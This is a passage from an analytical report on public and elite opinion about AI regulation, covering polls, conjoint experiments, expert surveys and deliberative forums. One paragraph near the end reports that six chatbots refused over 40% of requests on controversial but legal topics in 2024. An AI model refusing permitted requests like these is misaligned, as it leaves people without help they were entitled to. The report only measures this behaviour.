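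If Amodei is right, people should distrust many institutions about equally, and their distrust should change slowly. Anthropic's survey supports the first prediction, since respondents trusted governments and international bodies hardly more than companies. Fox News found that confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI had changed little since 2023. Evidence from other technologies also offers some support. The share of Americans who considered genetically modified food safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, despite a strong scientific consensus that it was safe, and IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that public trust in a technology depends partly on confidence in the institutions that sell and regulate it.

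The polls fit the second prediction poorly. Concern in Pew's polls rose by 14 points in about eight months and then stopped rising. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years before slipping from 31% to 27% in 2026, and that among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20% in one year. Suspicion that has built up over decades can explain low trust, but not easily why trust rises and falls from year to year.

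Polling on data centres gives the clearest evidence that people have specific complaints. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, and it gave those opponents a list of three possible reasons. Of them, 72% said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. A general dislike of technology companies would not obviously lead more people to choose electricity costs than noise, although people may pick a reason from a list without having thought of it themselves.

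Bad experiences with AI products are a weaker explanation. People who use AI most tend to be the least hostile to it. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. In Anthropic's survey, 70% of those who never used AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who used it every day at work. This may be partly because some people who disliked AI stopped using it. But most voters told Fox News in January that AI had made little difference to their lives, and slightly more thought it had helped them (26%) than harmed them (20%). The polls therefore fit better with worries about what AI might do to jobs, electricity bills and other people, and many of those who have these worries have hardly used the products.

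Baker's explanation is harder to test, because no poll asked people where their fears came from. The wish for caution is older than this year's warnings. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that an overwhelming majority of Americans wanted careful management of AI and robots, when more of them supported than opposed developing AI. Americans also fear job loss more than extinction, but Amodei and other executives have warned of both, so this ranking doesn't rule out their influence. To separate the three explanations, a pollster would have to follow the same people for several years, record how much they trusted companies before they formed a view of AI, and let them give their reasons in their own words. Annenberg has made a start by questioning 1,241 people twice, but only four months apart and with a fixed set of answers.

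## Survey experiments on what people choose when goals conflict

People can tell a pollster that AI should be safer without giving anything up. To learn how much safety matters to them, researchers have to make them choose between safety and something else they want, such as faster innovation. Researchers also have to separate the effect of safety on that choice from the effect of everything else in the question. This is hard to do by comparing ordinary polls, which may differ in date, sample and wording all at once.

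In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns each person one version of a question. The groups that see different versions are similar on average, so any gap between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features of the question at once.

### One choice from start to finish

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

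Imagine a respondent in Leeds who has reached the policing questions. She reads that AI could make the police more efficient, and that critics worry about bias, over-policing and privacy. She says how much she expects it to affect her, and whether for better or worse. Then she sees two proposals:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
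| Who would develop it | technology firms | government authorities |
| Where it would apply | international level | international level |

She chooses Proposal 1, and then rates each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Her choice alone doesn't show whether she cares about safety or prefers to leave the rules to companies. But the next respondent might see a safety proposal from a government beside an innovation proposal from companies. Across more than 128,000 pairs, safety proposals gave authority to governments as often as to companies, so people's views on who should regulate don't skew the comparison when the researchers count how often people chose safety proposals and how often they chose innovation ones.

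People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. One of them had to win, so those pairs pull both figures towards 50%. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time. Careless answers also pull the figures towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

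### Safety and innovation in seven countries

The other two preferences were about a quarter as large. Respondents favored government authority over company authority by about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by about the same margin. In either direct choice, they would pick the favored option only about 52% or 53% of the time.

The table shows how many percentage points more or less likely people were to choose a proposal when it had the named feature instead of its opposite. An asterisk marks results that could plausibly be due to chance.

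| Country | Safety, not innovation | Government, not companies | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

China is the main exception on safety. The effect there was small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072, against 0.05). The effect in India also narrowly missed that threshold. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, but they also agreed most strongly that it requires regulation. They cared most about having the government do the regulating, although some people may hesitate to tell a survey in an autocracy that they would rather trust a company. Brazilians slightly preferred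 self-regulation by technology firms.

Respondents in the two leading AI powers were exceptions to the general preference for international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference on average. The American average may hide a partisan split. Fox News found in May 2026 that about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently.

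People preferred safety by a similar margin in all three areas, from 11.8 points for policing to 13.7 for warfare. Their views on who should regulate AI depended more on how it was used. They had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI at work, but favoured governments for policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

The preference for safety was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. Respondents' views on income equality and public ownership, which the researchers used to place them on the left or right, made little difference. If people came to see AI as less risky, their preference for safety might weaken, but a one-time survey cannot show whether fear of AI makes people cautious or cautious people are more likely to fear it.

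Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation is badly out of line with what the public wants, above all in the United States, where they say policy emphasises innovation, self-regulation and national rules. Their model predicts that people would choose a proposal with those three features 41% of the time, compared with 59% for one that combined safety, government authority and international rules. But respondents' ratings suggest that they do not mind the difference much. On the seven-point scale, the favourite combination would score about 4.8 and the least favourite about 4.5, so on average people mildly support both. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence that a government would lose much perceived legitimacy by choosing the less popular one, although an average can hide a minority with strong feelings.

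### Educated high earners

The experiment also offers evidence on whether an elite is imposing caution on everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three, leaving out everyone in between. Safety raised the chance of choosing a proposal by 8.5 percentage points less among elite respondents than among the others, while government authority raised it by 8.6 points more. The groups did not differ clearly on international rules.

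In these figures, educated high earners are less cautious than other people, which fits Jack Clark's remark about elite opinion better than The Dossier's account of a fearful elite. But the group consists of people such as doctors and bank managers, and very few of them have any say over frontier AI. They also want governments in charge more than other people do, so their lower concern for safety doesn't mean they generally want companies left alone. In a separate analysis that adjusted for country, people with more education and higher incomes agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation.

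The comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before collecting the data. A larger problem is that it pools all seven countries. In the sample, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes by their own country's standards, compared with 13% of Americans and Germans. Indians and Chinese were also the most likely to be highly educated. The elite group therefore probably overrepresents India and China, where the preference for safety was weakest. One of the two also had by far the strongest preference for government authority.

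This could account for much of the gap. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of the elite group and 20% of the other group lived in India or China. Based on the average effects in the table, the elite group would then favour safety by about 8 points and the other group by about 14, even if education, income and occupation made no difference. Country alone would therefore explain nearly 6 points of the 8.5-point gap. Comparing the groups within each country would remove the problem.

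### The same ban with 63% and 21% support

A conjoint experiment shows how people weigh features the researchers have chosen, but the choice of options can matter just as much. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted on 10–11 June, that presented the same ban alongside different alternatives. The ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until more research had proved them safe.

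| Choice | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or required guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Voters with consistent preferences could produce these shifts. Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least should choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. The institute reads the 63% as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated, which seems right. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) offered no alternative to a temporary pause and found 67% in favour, close to the higher figure. An advocate who quotes either number without the alternative leaves out the most important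 part of the question. Companies that defeat moderate rules might also increase support for a ban.

The institute says it set most policies against their strongest objection, but the full question wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that it did not always do so. The largest majority in any of its choices between two approaches, 78% to 8% for guardrails over no regulation, came from a question that mentioned bioweapons and AI escaping human control but no drawbacks of guardrails. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from that 78% down to 59% for safety testing by government experts, where voters also read that testing could slow American AI and give the government too much influence over companies. A majority chose oversight on all eight questions, so although the wording affects the size of the majority, it probably does not determine whether there is one.

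One of the eight questions asked voters about a formal safety review before companies could release the most advanced models. Voters read an argument that powerful AI should face checks like other products that affect public safety, and critics' objection that the review could "give government officials too much control over which AI products reach the public". The question was reasonably balanced, and voters supported the review by 65% to 19%. This is some of the best evidence that most Americans would accept a limit on their own access, at least if it applied to everyone until a model had passed. The survey did not ask whether a company should be free to give a model to its partners and refuse it to the public.

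Voters also wanted to keep AI from foreign rivals. Asked to choose a priority, 71% preferred keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers freedom to innovate and bring the benefits to the public. Yet only 19% chose to help American companies develop AI quickly when the alternative was a safety review. Most voters supported staying ahead when it was presented as defence, but not when it meant fewer checks. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) similarly found that voters chose regulation even if America might lose its lead.

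The two studies also found very different levels of support for government over company control. The institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the conjoint experiment, Americans would have chosen government over company authority only about 52% of the time. The institute asked about this issue alone and told respondents that companies would check their own compliance under the company-led option. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had two other features to consider and saw no such warning. Many Americans may therefore have only a weak preference for government control.

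The institute campaigns for regulation, and its *New Polling* (2026) promotes an earlier survey with the message that voters "want lawmakers to act". Its June respondents came from opt-in web panels. The institute says it used split samples to test different framings but does not give the size of any group, so readers cannot tell which questions formed an experiment or whether the same people answered all of them. The sponsor's bias does not easily explain the large swings in support for a ban, since the lower figure is less helpful to campaigners for a pause.

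Resentment of powerful people can also increase support for regulation. In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* surveyed 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages. It found that the only message that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK presented regulation as a way to limit billionaires' power over technology. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business message. These voters apparently saw regulating AI as a way to resist an elite, whereas Howard and Zuckerberg fear that it would strengthen one.

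### Does it matter who made the decision?

If people object to elite control itself, they should accept a decision less readily when an elite makes it, even if they would have made the same decision themselves. Researchers can test this by holding a decision fixed and randomly varying who makes it. Several experiments use a similar design, but none concerns halting AI.

The closest experiment is about a technology company's power over its users. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), researchers showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts, and randomly attributed them to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier work had suggested that juries would seem most legitimate because they represent ordinary people.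 Whether users agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they found the process more than who had made the decision.

If the same is true of AI, people who think it is moving too fast might accept a halt from almost anyone, and people who want faster progress might reject one from even the fairest process. Acceptance would then be poor evidence that the decision-maker had a right to decide, and it could disappear as soon as the decision-maker did something unpopular. One participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), an experiment on group decision-making, said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". However, removing a Facebook post affects far fewer people than halting AI would, and people may care more about the process when the stakes are higher.

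Experts were less popular in Italy. Vittori et al. (2024) asked Italians about different ways of deciding two divisive policies and found that they most liked a referendum in which citizens decided alone. They also liked parliament to consult experts before deciding. Italians, too, judged a process partly by whether it was likely to give them what they wanted. The two results may be compatible, because deciding whether a post breaks a rule is closer to a technical judgement, while deciding a divisive policy is mostly a choice between values. People may want experts for the first and a vote for the second, much as Dahl recommended. A decision to halt AI involves both, so we can't predict from either experiment which body the public would prefer.

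Germann et al. (2022) noted in *Scaling Up* that only a few studies had tested whether citizens' assemblies make decisions seem more legitimate, and that their results were inconsistent. Those studies also had not covered what happens after an assembly makes its recommendation. Most assemblies only advise, so Germann et al. designed an experiment in Ireland in which parliament might reject the advice. A government could similarly ask an assembly whether to halt an AI project and then overrule it.

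Experiments can also measure the three sources of legitimacy separately. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, a 2020 experiment, tested how people judge the use of AI in making policy, not who they think should govern AI. Participants gave the existing European Union process the highest score for input legitimacy, but for throughput and output they rated it no differently from a process that combined it with algorithms. They considered decisions based on algorithms alone the least legitimate in all three respects. Who takes part evidently affects people's judgements even when they expect an equally good process and result.

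Researchers could run a similar experiment on frontier AI by describing the same six-month halt to a training run and randomly attributing it to the company, a federal agency, Congress, a citizens' assembly or an international body. Other respondents would read that the same body had let the run continue, which would separate liking the result from respecting the decision-maker. Researchers would then ask people whether they accepted the decision and whether the body had the right to make it. They would need a large sample, because even with 1,000 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 4 points and could miss an effect as small as the 3-point preference for government authority in the conjoint experiment.

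### Proposals that cost nothing

Participants' choices in these experiments had no consequences for them. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents knew that a proposal would strengthen either safety or innovation, but not by how much or what they would lose. A person might choose safety if it meant slightly slower chatbots but refuse it if it meant waiting five more years for a cancer treatment. The experiment measures which goal people prefer in the abstract, but not how large a loss would change their minds.

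People's preferences in the abstract can reverse when they learn the details. *FOCUS POLL*, by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, found that American voters leaned against using AI in war in general. But when the poll described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more voters supported this use than opposed it, because they distinguished between a tool for analysis and a machine that decides. Support for restricting AI could change just as much once voters know which model the restriction covers and who would lose access to it.

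Every proposal in the conjoint experiment was also a form of regulation, and none would have banned a system, paused its development or withheld it from the public. People who wanted a ban or no rules at all still had to choose between two regulatory proposals. The proposals covered AI at work, in policing and in war, so the preference for safety may reflect worries about layoffs, surveillance and drones more than fear that AI could help someone start a pandemic or escape human control. The AI Policy Institute did ask about a ban, but didn't specify how long it might last or what it would cost.

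## How elites' views compare with the public's

Polling only the public cannot show whether an elite is imposing its own fears on everyone else. If restrictions come from an elite that fears what ordinary people would do with AI, that elite should want more restriction than the public does and should underrate ordinary people. Neither prediction is a perfect test, since specialists might want stricter limits only because they know more about the danger, and one company could despise its customers even if most experts respected them.

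### Whether AI experts want more restriction

The best comparison comes from the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which put many of the same questions to both groups. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. All the experts lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI.

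| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Want more control over AI in my own life | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
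| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as other Americans to expect AI to be good for the country, but no more likely to worry about weak regulation. The first prediction therefore fails for this elite. The experts' optimism did not make them much less keen on regulation either, since someone can expect AI to improve cancer diagnosis and still want rules about who sees the scans. One expert at a non-profit told the researchers that too much regulation would make the country fall behind, and that having no guardrails would be "wild".

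Knowing more only partly explains the experts' optimism. They work in the field, so they have good reason to expect AI to benefit them personally, whereas a cashier may not. They also have much more experience with the products. According to the chapter *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and experts who had used one were nearly twice as likely as users among the public to find it very helpful. A third of the public were unsure whether AI would help or harm them, compared with 9% of experts.

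Pew did not weight the expert sample, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the results describe only the experts who replied. Of these, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Those two figures and the overall 56% imply that about three-quarters of the sample were men. This imbalance widens the gap in optimism between experts and the public, but with equal numbers of men and women the overall figure would still have been about 50%, almost three times the public's 17%.

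A more serious problem is that the survey measured the wrong kind of restriction for this dispute. The question about control concerned AI in people's own lives, and one expert who worried about consent gave the example of facial scans at airports. Someone who wants to refuse such a scan wants protection from institutions that use AI, which is almost the opposite of wanting institutions to limit what people may do with it. The question about regulation did not distinguish rules for companies from rules for users, and neither question covered a company's decision to keep its best model from the public.

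The experts were also a broad group, and few of them can have had any say over access to a frontier model. If the staff who write a laboratory's access rules are far more fearful than the average conference speaker, Pew's totals would not show it. The survey does show that views differed by workplace, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Industry staff may know about safeguards that academics cannot see, or they may trust their own colleagues too much. Excessive trust would support Konwinski's criticism of companies that see themselves as fit to govern the technology.

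Jack Clark said in 2023 that popular opinion was more cautious about AI than elite opinion. He was responding to a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In the same poll, 65% supported making developers show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and 11% opposed this. The poll had no separate sample of experts or officials, so Clark was comparing its results with his own impression of what influential people thought. Pew's later survey supports him on hopes and fears about AI, as does Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which educated high earners had a weaker preference for safety. But in Pew's survey, experts and the public gave nearly the same answers on regulation.

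### What elites get wrong about public opinion

Politicians can badly misjudge what voters think, even though they need to know it to keep their jobs. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys from 2012 and 2014 that asked 3,765 American state politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but the pattern held across states, districts and methods of measurement.

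This shows that an elite can misread the public even when it has a strong reason not to. It does not show that the elite looks down on the public, since a legislator who overestimates how conservative voters are may still think them honest and sensible. The study also did not concern AI, where it is unclear which position counts as conservative. It therefore offers little more than a reason to distrust anyone, in government or in a company, who claims without evidence to know what the public will accept.

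Later research on unelected elites gives a different account of their mistakes about public opinion. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, a researcher describes a large "false consensus effect", in which elites tend to assume the public agrees with them. The researchers expected the effect to be stronger among people who relied on partisan sources of information, but it was not. The interviewer observed that this study gave less support to the idea that elites generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

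False consensus fits poorly with contempt for the public, because people who project their own opinions onto the public are crediting it with views they consider sound. If the effect extends to AI, an expert excited about the technology will tend to underestimate how many people are worried about it. An official who wants strict limits will assume that voters do too, as will a supporter of open models about openness. The official and the open-model supporter could both feel that they were defending ordinary people against an elite.

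Pew's experts also disagreed with the public about how often Americans interact with AI. McClain and colleagues found that 79% of the experts thought Americans did so several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of adults said that they did. The experts may be right, since many people probably don't notice the AI that sorts their social media posts or checks their card payments. Even so, an expert who believes that nearly everybody already uses AI all day may misjudge how a new product or restriction will look to someone who thinks they rarely use it.

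### Officials who fear panic

Disaster research deals more directly with the charge that elites think badly of ordinary people. Howard borrowed the phrase "elite panic" from this field. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes that the phrase could mean that elites fear panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. An official who fears panic might delay a warning because he expects people to trample one another on the way out. An official who panics might close a whole city over a threat to one building. The paper's many examples include Clarke and Chess's own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which someone mailed deadly bacteria in the United States.

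In *Elite Panic*, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, who helped to popularise the idea, reproduced part of an interview with the writer Rebecca Solnit. Solnit said that decades of cautious research had given disaster sociologists "enormous confidence in human nature" and made them deeply critical of authority, and that elites tend to see human nature as selfish and monstrous. Her claim is much broader than that of Clarke and Chess, who called their own argument "evocative, not definitive".

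Examples can show that officials sometimes withhold information because they fear panic, but not how often. To find out, researchers would also have to count the officials who had the same fear but issued a warning anyway. Motives are hard to establish even in a single case. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Mayor Bill de Blasio told New Yorkers to go about their lives, and he later said he had wanted to avoid panic. He may have feared how people would behave, or he may have misjudged the virus and later given a more flattering explanation.

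The comparison with AI is also looser than Howard suggests. Research suggests that officials who fear panic in a disaster are usually wrong, because most people help one another. People who want to restrict a model because of rare misuse already assume that almost everyone is harmless, so evidence that most people behave well does not refute their argument. AI executives such as Amodei have also warned the public about their own products, whereas an official who feared panic would withhold such warnings. The idea of elite panic would apply better to a company that hid a dangerous incident because it did not trust the public to stay calm.

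### Ordinary people who distrust other people

Some members of the public, like elites, think that other people are easily fooled. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States. They asked how serious a problem false news was and measured five attitudes that might explain the answers, including dislike of new technology, a belief that the world is dangerous, and the *third-person effect*, the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced than oneself.

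Of the five attitudes, the third-person effect correlated most strongly with worry about misinformation, at 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. None of the other four exceeded 0.17 in either country. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that various people could spot false news.

| Who can spot false news | Average in Britain | Average in the United States |
|---|---|---|
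| I can | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| My friends and family can | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general can | 3.47 | 3.27 |

In Altay and Acerbi's two surveys, worry about misinformation was associated with doubts about people in general but had no clear connection with doubts about friends and family. Across both surveys, 77% of participants considered people in general more vulnerable to misinformation than themselves, and 18% considered themselves more vulnerable.

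Some of the 77% may be right, since the typical participant had a university degree, and Altay and Acerbi say that their figures do not prove overconfidence. But no more than half of a population can be better than its median member at spotting lies, so if the whole public answered this way, many people would be overestimating their ability. Altay and Acerbi also think that the participants underestimated other people. They cite research in which people were generally good at identifying false news, and better at that than at identifying true news.

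The title of Altay and Acerbi's paper claims more than their surveys can establish. They did not randomly lead some participants to think worse of other people and measure whether they became more worried, so people who were already alarmed about misinformation could have concluded that others must be falling for it. The link is also modest, since the five attitudes together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in worry. In their second pair of surveys, worried people were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation, but they only said what they would do, and few people who say they would share a headline go on to share it.

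Even with these limits, the findings complicate the accusation against elites. If most people doubt the judgement of strangers, then the staff of an AI company share this doubt with their customers. A company that limits its chatbot because it thinks users are gullible may be acting on a prejudice that users hold about one another. The prejudice could still be inaccurate and the limit unfair. But putting the public in charge might not remove distrust of ordinary people from the rules, because voters can restrict others while feeling sure that they need no restriction themselves.

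Such distrust could weaken democracy in another way. Altay and Acerbi suggest that people will regard democratic decisions as less legitimate if they think their fellow citizens are irrational. This suggests one reason why people might prefer independent experts to elected bodies as judges of AI. Altay and Acerbi also cite a study that found that people who think others are gullible are more likely to support censorship, but an analysis of many studies, which they also cite, found this link to be small at best.

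The surveys asked whether other people could recognise false news, whereas restrictions on a model with strong hacking abilities guard against people who intend to cause harm.

### Public support for limits on what AI will produce

Much of the public wants AI to refuse some requests. In October 2024, The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank that campaigns for free expression, ran a survey in 33 countries with YouGov and its partners. More than 52,000 people took part, according to Latham. The survey found strong support for letting governments and technology companies restrict generative AI, which produces text, images or video. People were more willing to leave social media unregulated, or to let the platforms regulate themselves, than to do the same for generative AI.

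The think tank's executive director, Jacob Mchangama, gave more detail in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Fake videos or images of politicians had the least support, with no more than 38% approving of them in any country. Regulation by governments and companies together was the most popular option in every country except Taiwan. Reason reports that 53% of respondents in the United States supported government regulation of AI-generated speech.

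Large parts of the public support these limits on access. The results are more credible because the sponsor did not welcome them. Mchangama warns that such limits could turn AI into a tool of censorship, and he argues that a democracy must protect some freedoms even when a majority would give them up. This is a serious objection to the public's preference, so it cannot also support the claim that an elite forced these limits on an unwilling public.

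The survey gives less reason to think people want these limits because they distrust one another. Mchangama told Latham that a majority of Americans would allow someone to insult the flag, but a much smaller share would allow it if the person used AI. The insult and the citizen are the same in both cases, so the difference must have something to do with the tool. People may worry that AI makes offensive material too easy to produce in bulk. They may also feel that a company's product should not help with an insult they would tolerate from a person. Offensive speech is unpopular even without AI. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that only 17% of respondents to an international survey about social media thought users should be free to post offensive content criticising certain groups.

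Companies seem to have moved in the other direction. The Future of Free Speech gave six major chatbots 268 requests about controversial but legal subjects, such as transgender athletes and the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the requests in 2024 and about 25% a year later. Nobody asked the public about those requests, and many people who oppose fake videos of politicians would probably expect a chatbot to discuss transgender athletes. But we would not expect companies determined to protect the public from controversial ideas to loosen their rules in this way.

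Support for limits on AI's output falls when people think about who might abuse them. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 47% prioritized free speech in politics, even if that let some deceptive content through, while 41% prioritized protecting people from misinformation. In January, FIRE (2026) polled 1,000 Americans and found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating what people express with it, so at least 44% of respondents had both concerns. These figures are more useful than the poll's finding that 92% thought it at least somewhat important to protect free speech when regulating AI, because few people would tell a free-speech group that free speech is unimportant.

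Americans' support for restricting some online content has also fallen since the first chatbots became popular. Reason's *Fewer People Support Censoring False Information Online* reports that in Pew's surveys, the share who wanted the government to restrict extremely violent content fell from 60% in 2023 to 52% in 2025, and the share who wanted technology companies to do so fell from 71% to 58%. If opinions about AI have moved in the same way, the survey from October 2024 may overstate how much restriction people want now.

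All this evidence concerns limits that would apply to every user. Someone who wants chatbots to refuse to make fake videos of politicians may still object to a laboratory giving its business partners a version that makes them. The surveys also focused on offence and deception, and a person could want AI to speak freely about religion but refuse to help anyone design a pathogen. The surveys are good evidence that the public accepts some filtering, but they don't show whether it accepts tiered access.

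### A more direct test

None of these studies compared what the designers of access restrictions believe about users with how often users misuse a model. Before a model is released, a researcher could ask safety and policy staff at several laboratories to estimate how many users per million would try to use it for fraud, hacking or weapons, and how many would succeed. Independent auditors could later check the estimates against the companies' records.

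The records would be hard to interpret. Criminals who expect a refusal may never ask, so the restrictions would lower the rate the researchers were trying to measure, and some who did ask would escape detection. The most dangerous misuse would also be too rare to count. If one user in 10 million would attempt a catastrophe, a sample of a million users would contain no such person about 90% of the time. Even at ten times that rate, the sample would contain none about 37% of the time. The study could show whether designers exaggerate common crimes such as fraud, but it could reveal little about the catastrophes that companies cite to justify their strictest limits.

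Researchers could better test whether the same designers hold the public in contempt by also asking them how likely their own colleagues and business partners are to misuse AI. Designers who overestimated misuse by everyone would merely be cautious. The critics' accusation would be much stronger if the designers overestimated misuse by the public but underestimated it among insiders.

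## Organised public deliberation on AI

Many people who answer polls about AI have heard little about it, so organisers of public deliberation try to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about and debate an issue. They mostly use citizens' assemblies, whose members make recommendations together, and deliberative polls, whose participants answer the same survey before and after discussing the issue. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s.

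### How the two methods work

Organisers start by selecting people at random, because responses to open consultations come mostly from people with strong feelings or something to gain. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* warns that such people may be highly unrepresentative. Random selection gives quieter people the same chance of being invited, though they can still decline.

Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers usually check the briefing for balance. An ordinary poll gives respondents at most a sentence or two of context, and the AI Policy Institute's experiments showed how much the choice of context can affect their answers.

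Participants then hold discussions in small groups, often of eight to ten people. Unlike people who fill in a questionnaire alone, they may have to defend their answers and hear how a rule would affect someone with a different job. A moderator keeps confident speakers from taking all the time. In Stanford University's online polls, software does this by managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who have stayed silent. Each group also chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, which lets participants correct factual mistakes and see what is in dispute.

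A deliberative poll ends with a second survey, so participants don't have to reach agreement and researchers can measure how far opinion moved. An assembly usually ends with a vote on recommendations. Its members can propose something the organisers never considered, but nobody knows how much their views changed unless someone also surveyed them at the start.

Opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation, such as a news story between the two surveys. Stanford's researchers therefore also survey a control group twice without inviting its members to the discussion. Only a change larger than the control group's is good evidence that deliberation had an effect. *DeliberationBench (2026)* summarises research on earlier deliberative polls, in which participants gained knowledge and their average opinions often changed substantially.

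### Opinions before and after Meta's 2023 forum

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on chatbots for Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, while 1,108 others served as control groups. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement before and after the discussion.

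| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

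Participants did not become generally more or less willing to restrict AI. They turned against the secret use of personal conversations, but more of them accepted this use if people were notified and had control over it. On other proposals, views shifted in different directions in different countries. Compared with their control groups, German participants became more willing to let people have romantic relationships with chatbots, while Spanish participants became more supportive of limiting chatbots built for one task to that task.

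Some of these changes are smaller when compared with the control groups. American participants' average rating of secret use fell by about 0.97 points, but the American control group's also fell by nearly 0.4, so deliberation can explain only about 0.6 points of the fall. In the United States, 4 of the 36 measures changed significantly more among participants than in the control group, and chance alone would produce about two. Deliberation had clearer effects in Spain, where 11 measures did.

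It is also uncertain whether the discussion made people see AI more positively. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the surveys, so some may have changed their view because they had tried one. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control groups on the proposals, but not on how positively they saw AI.

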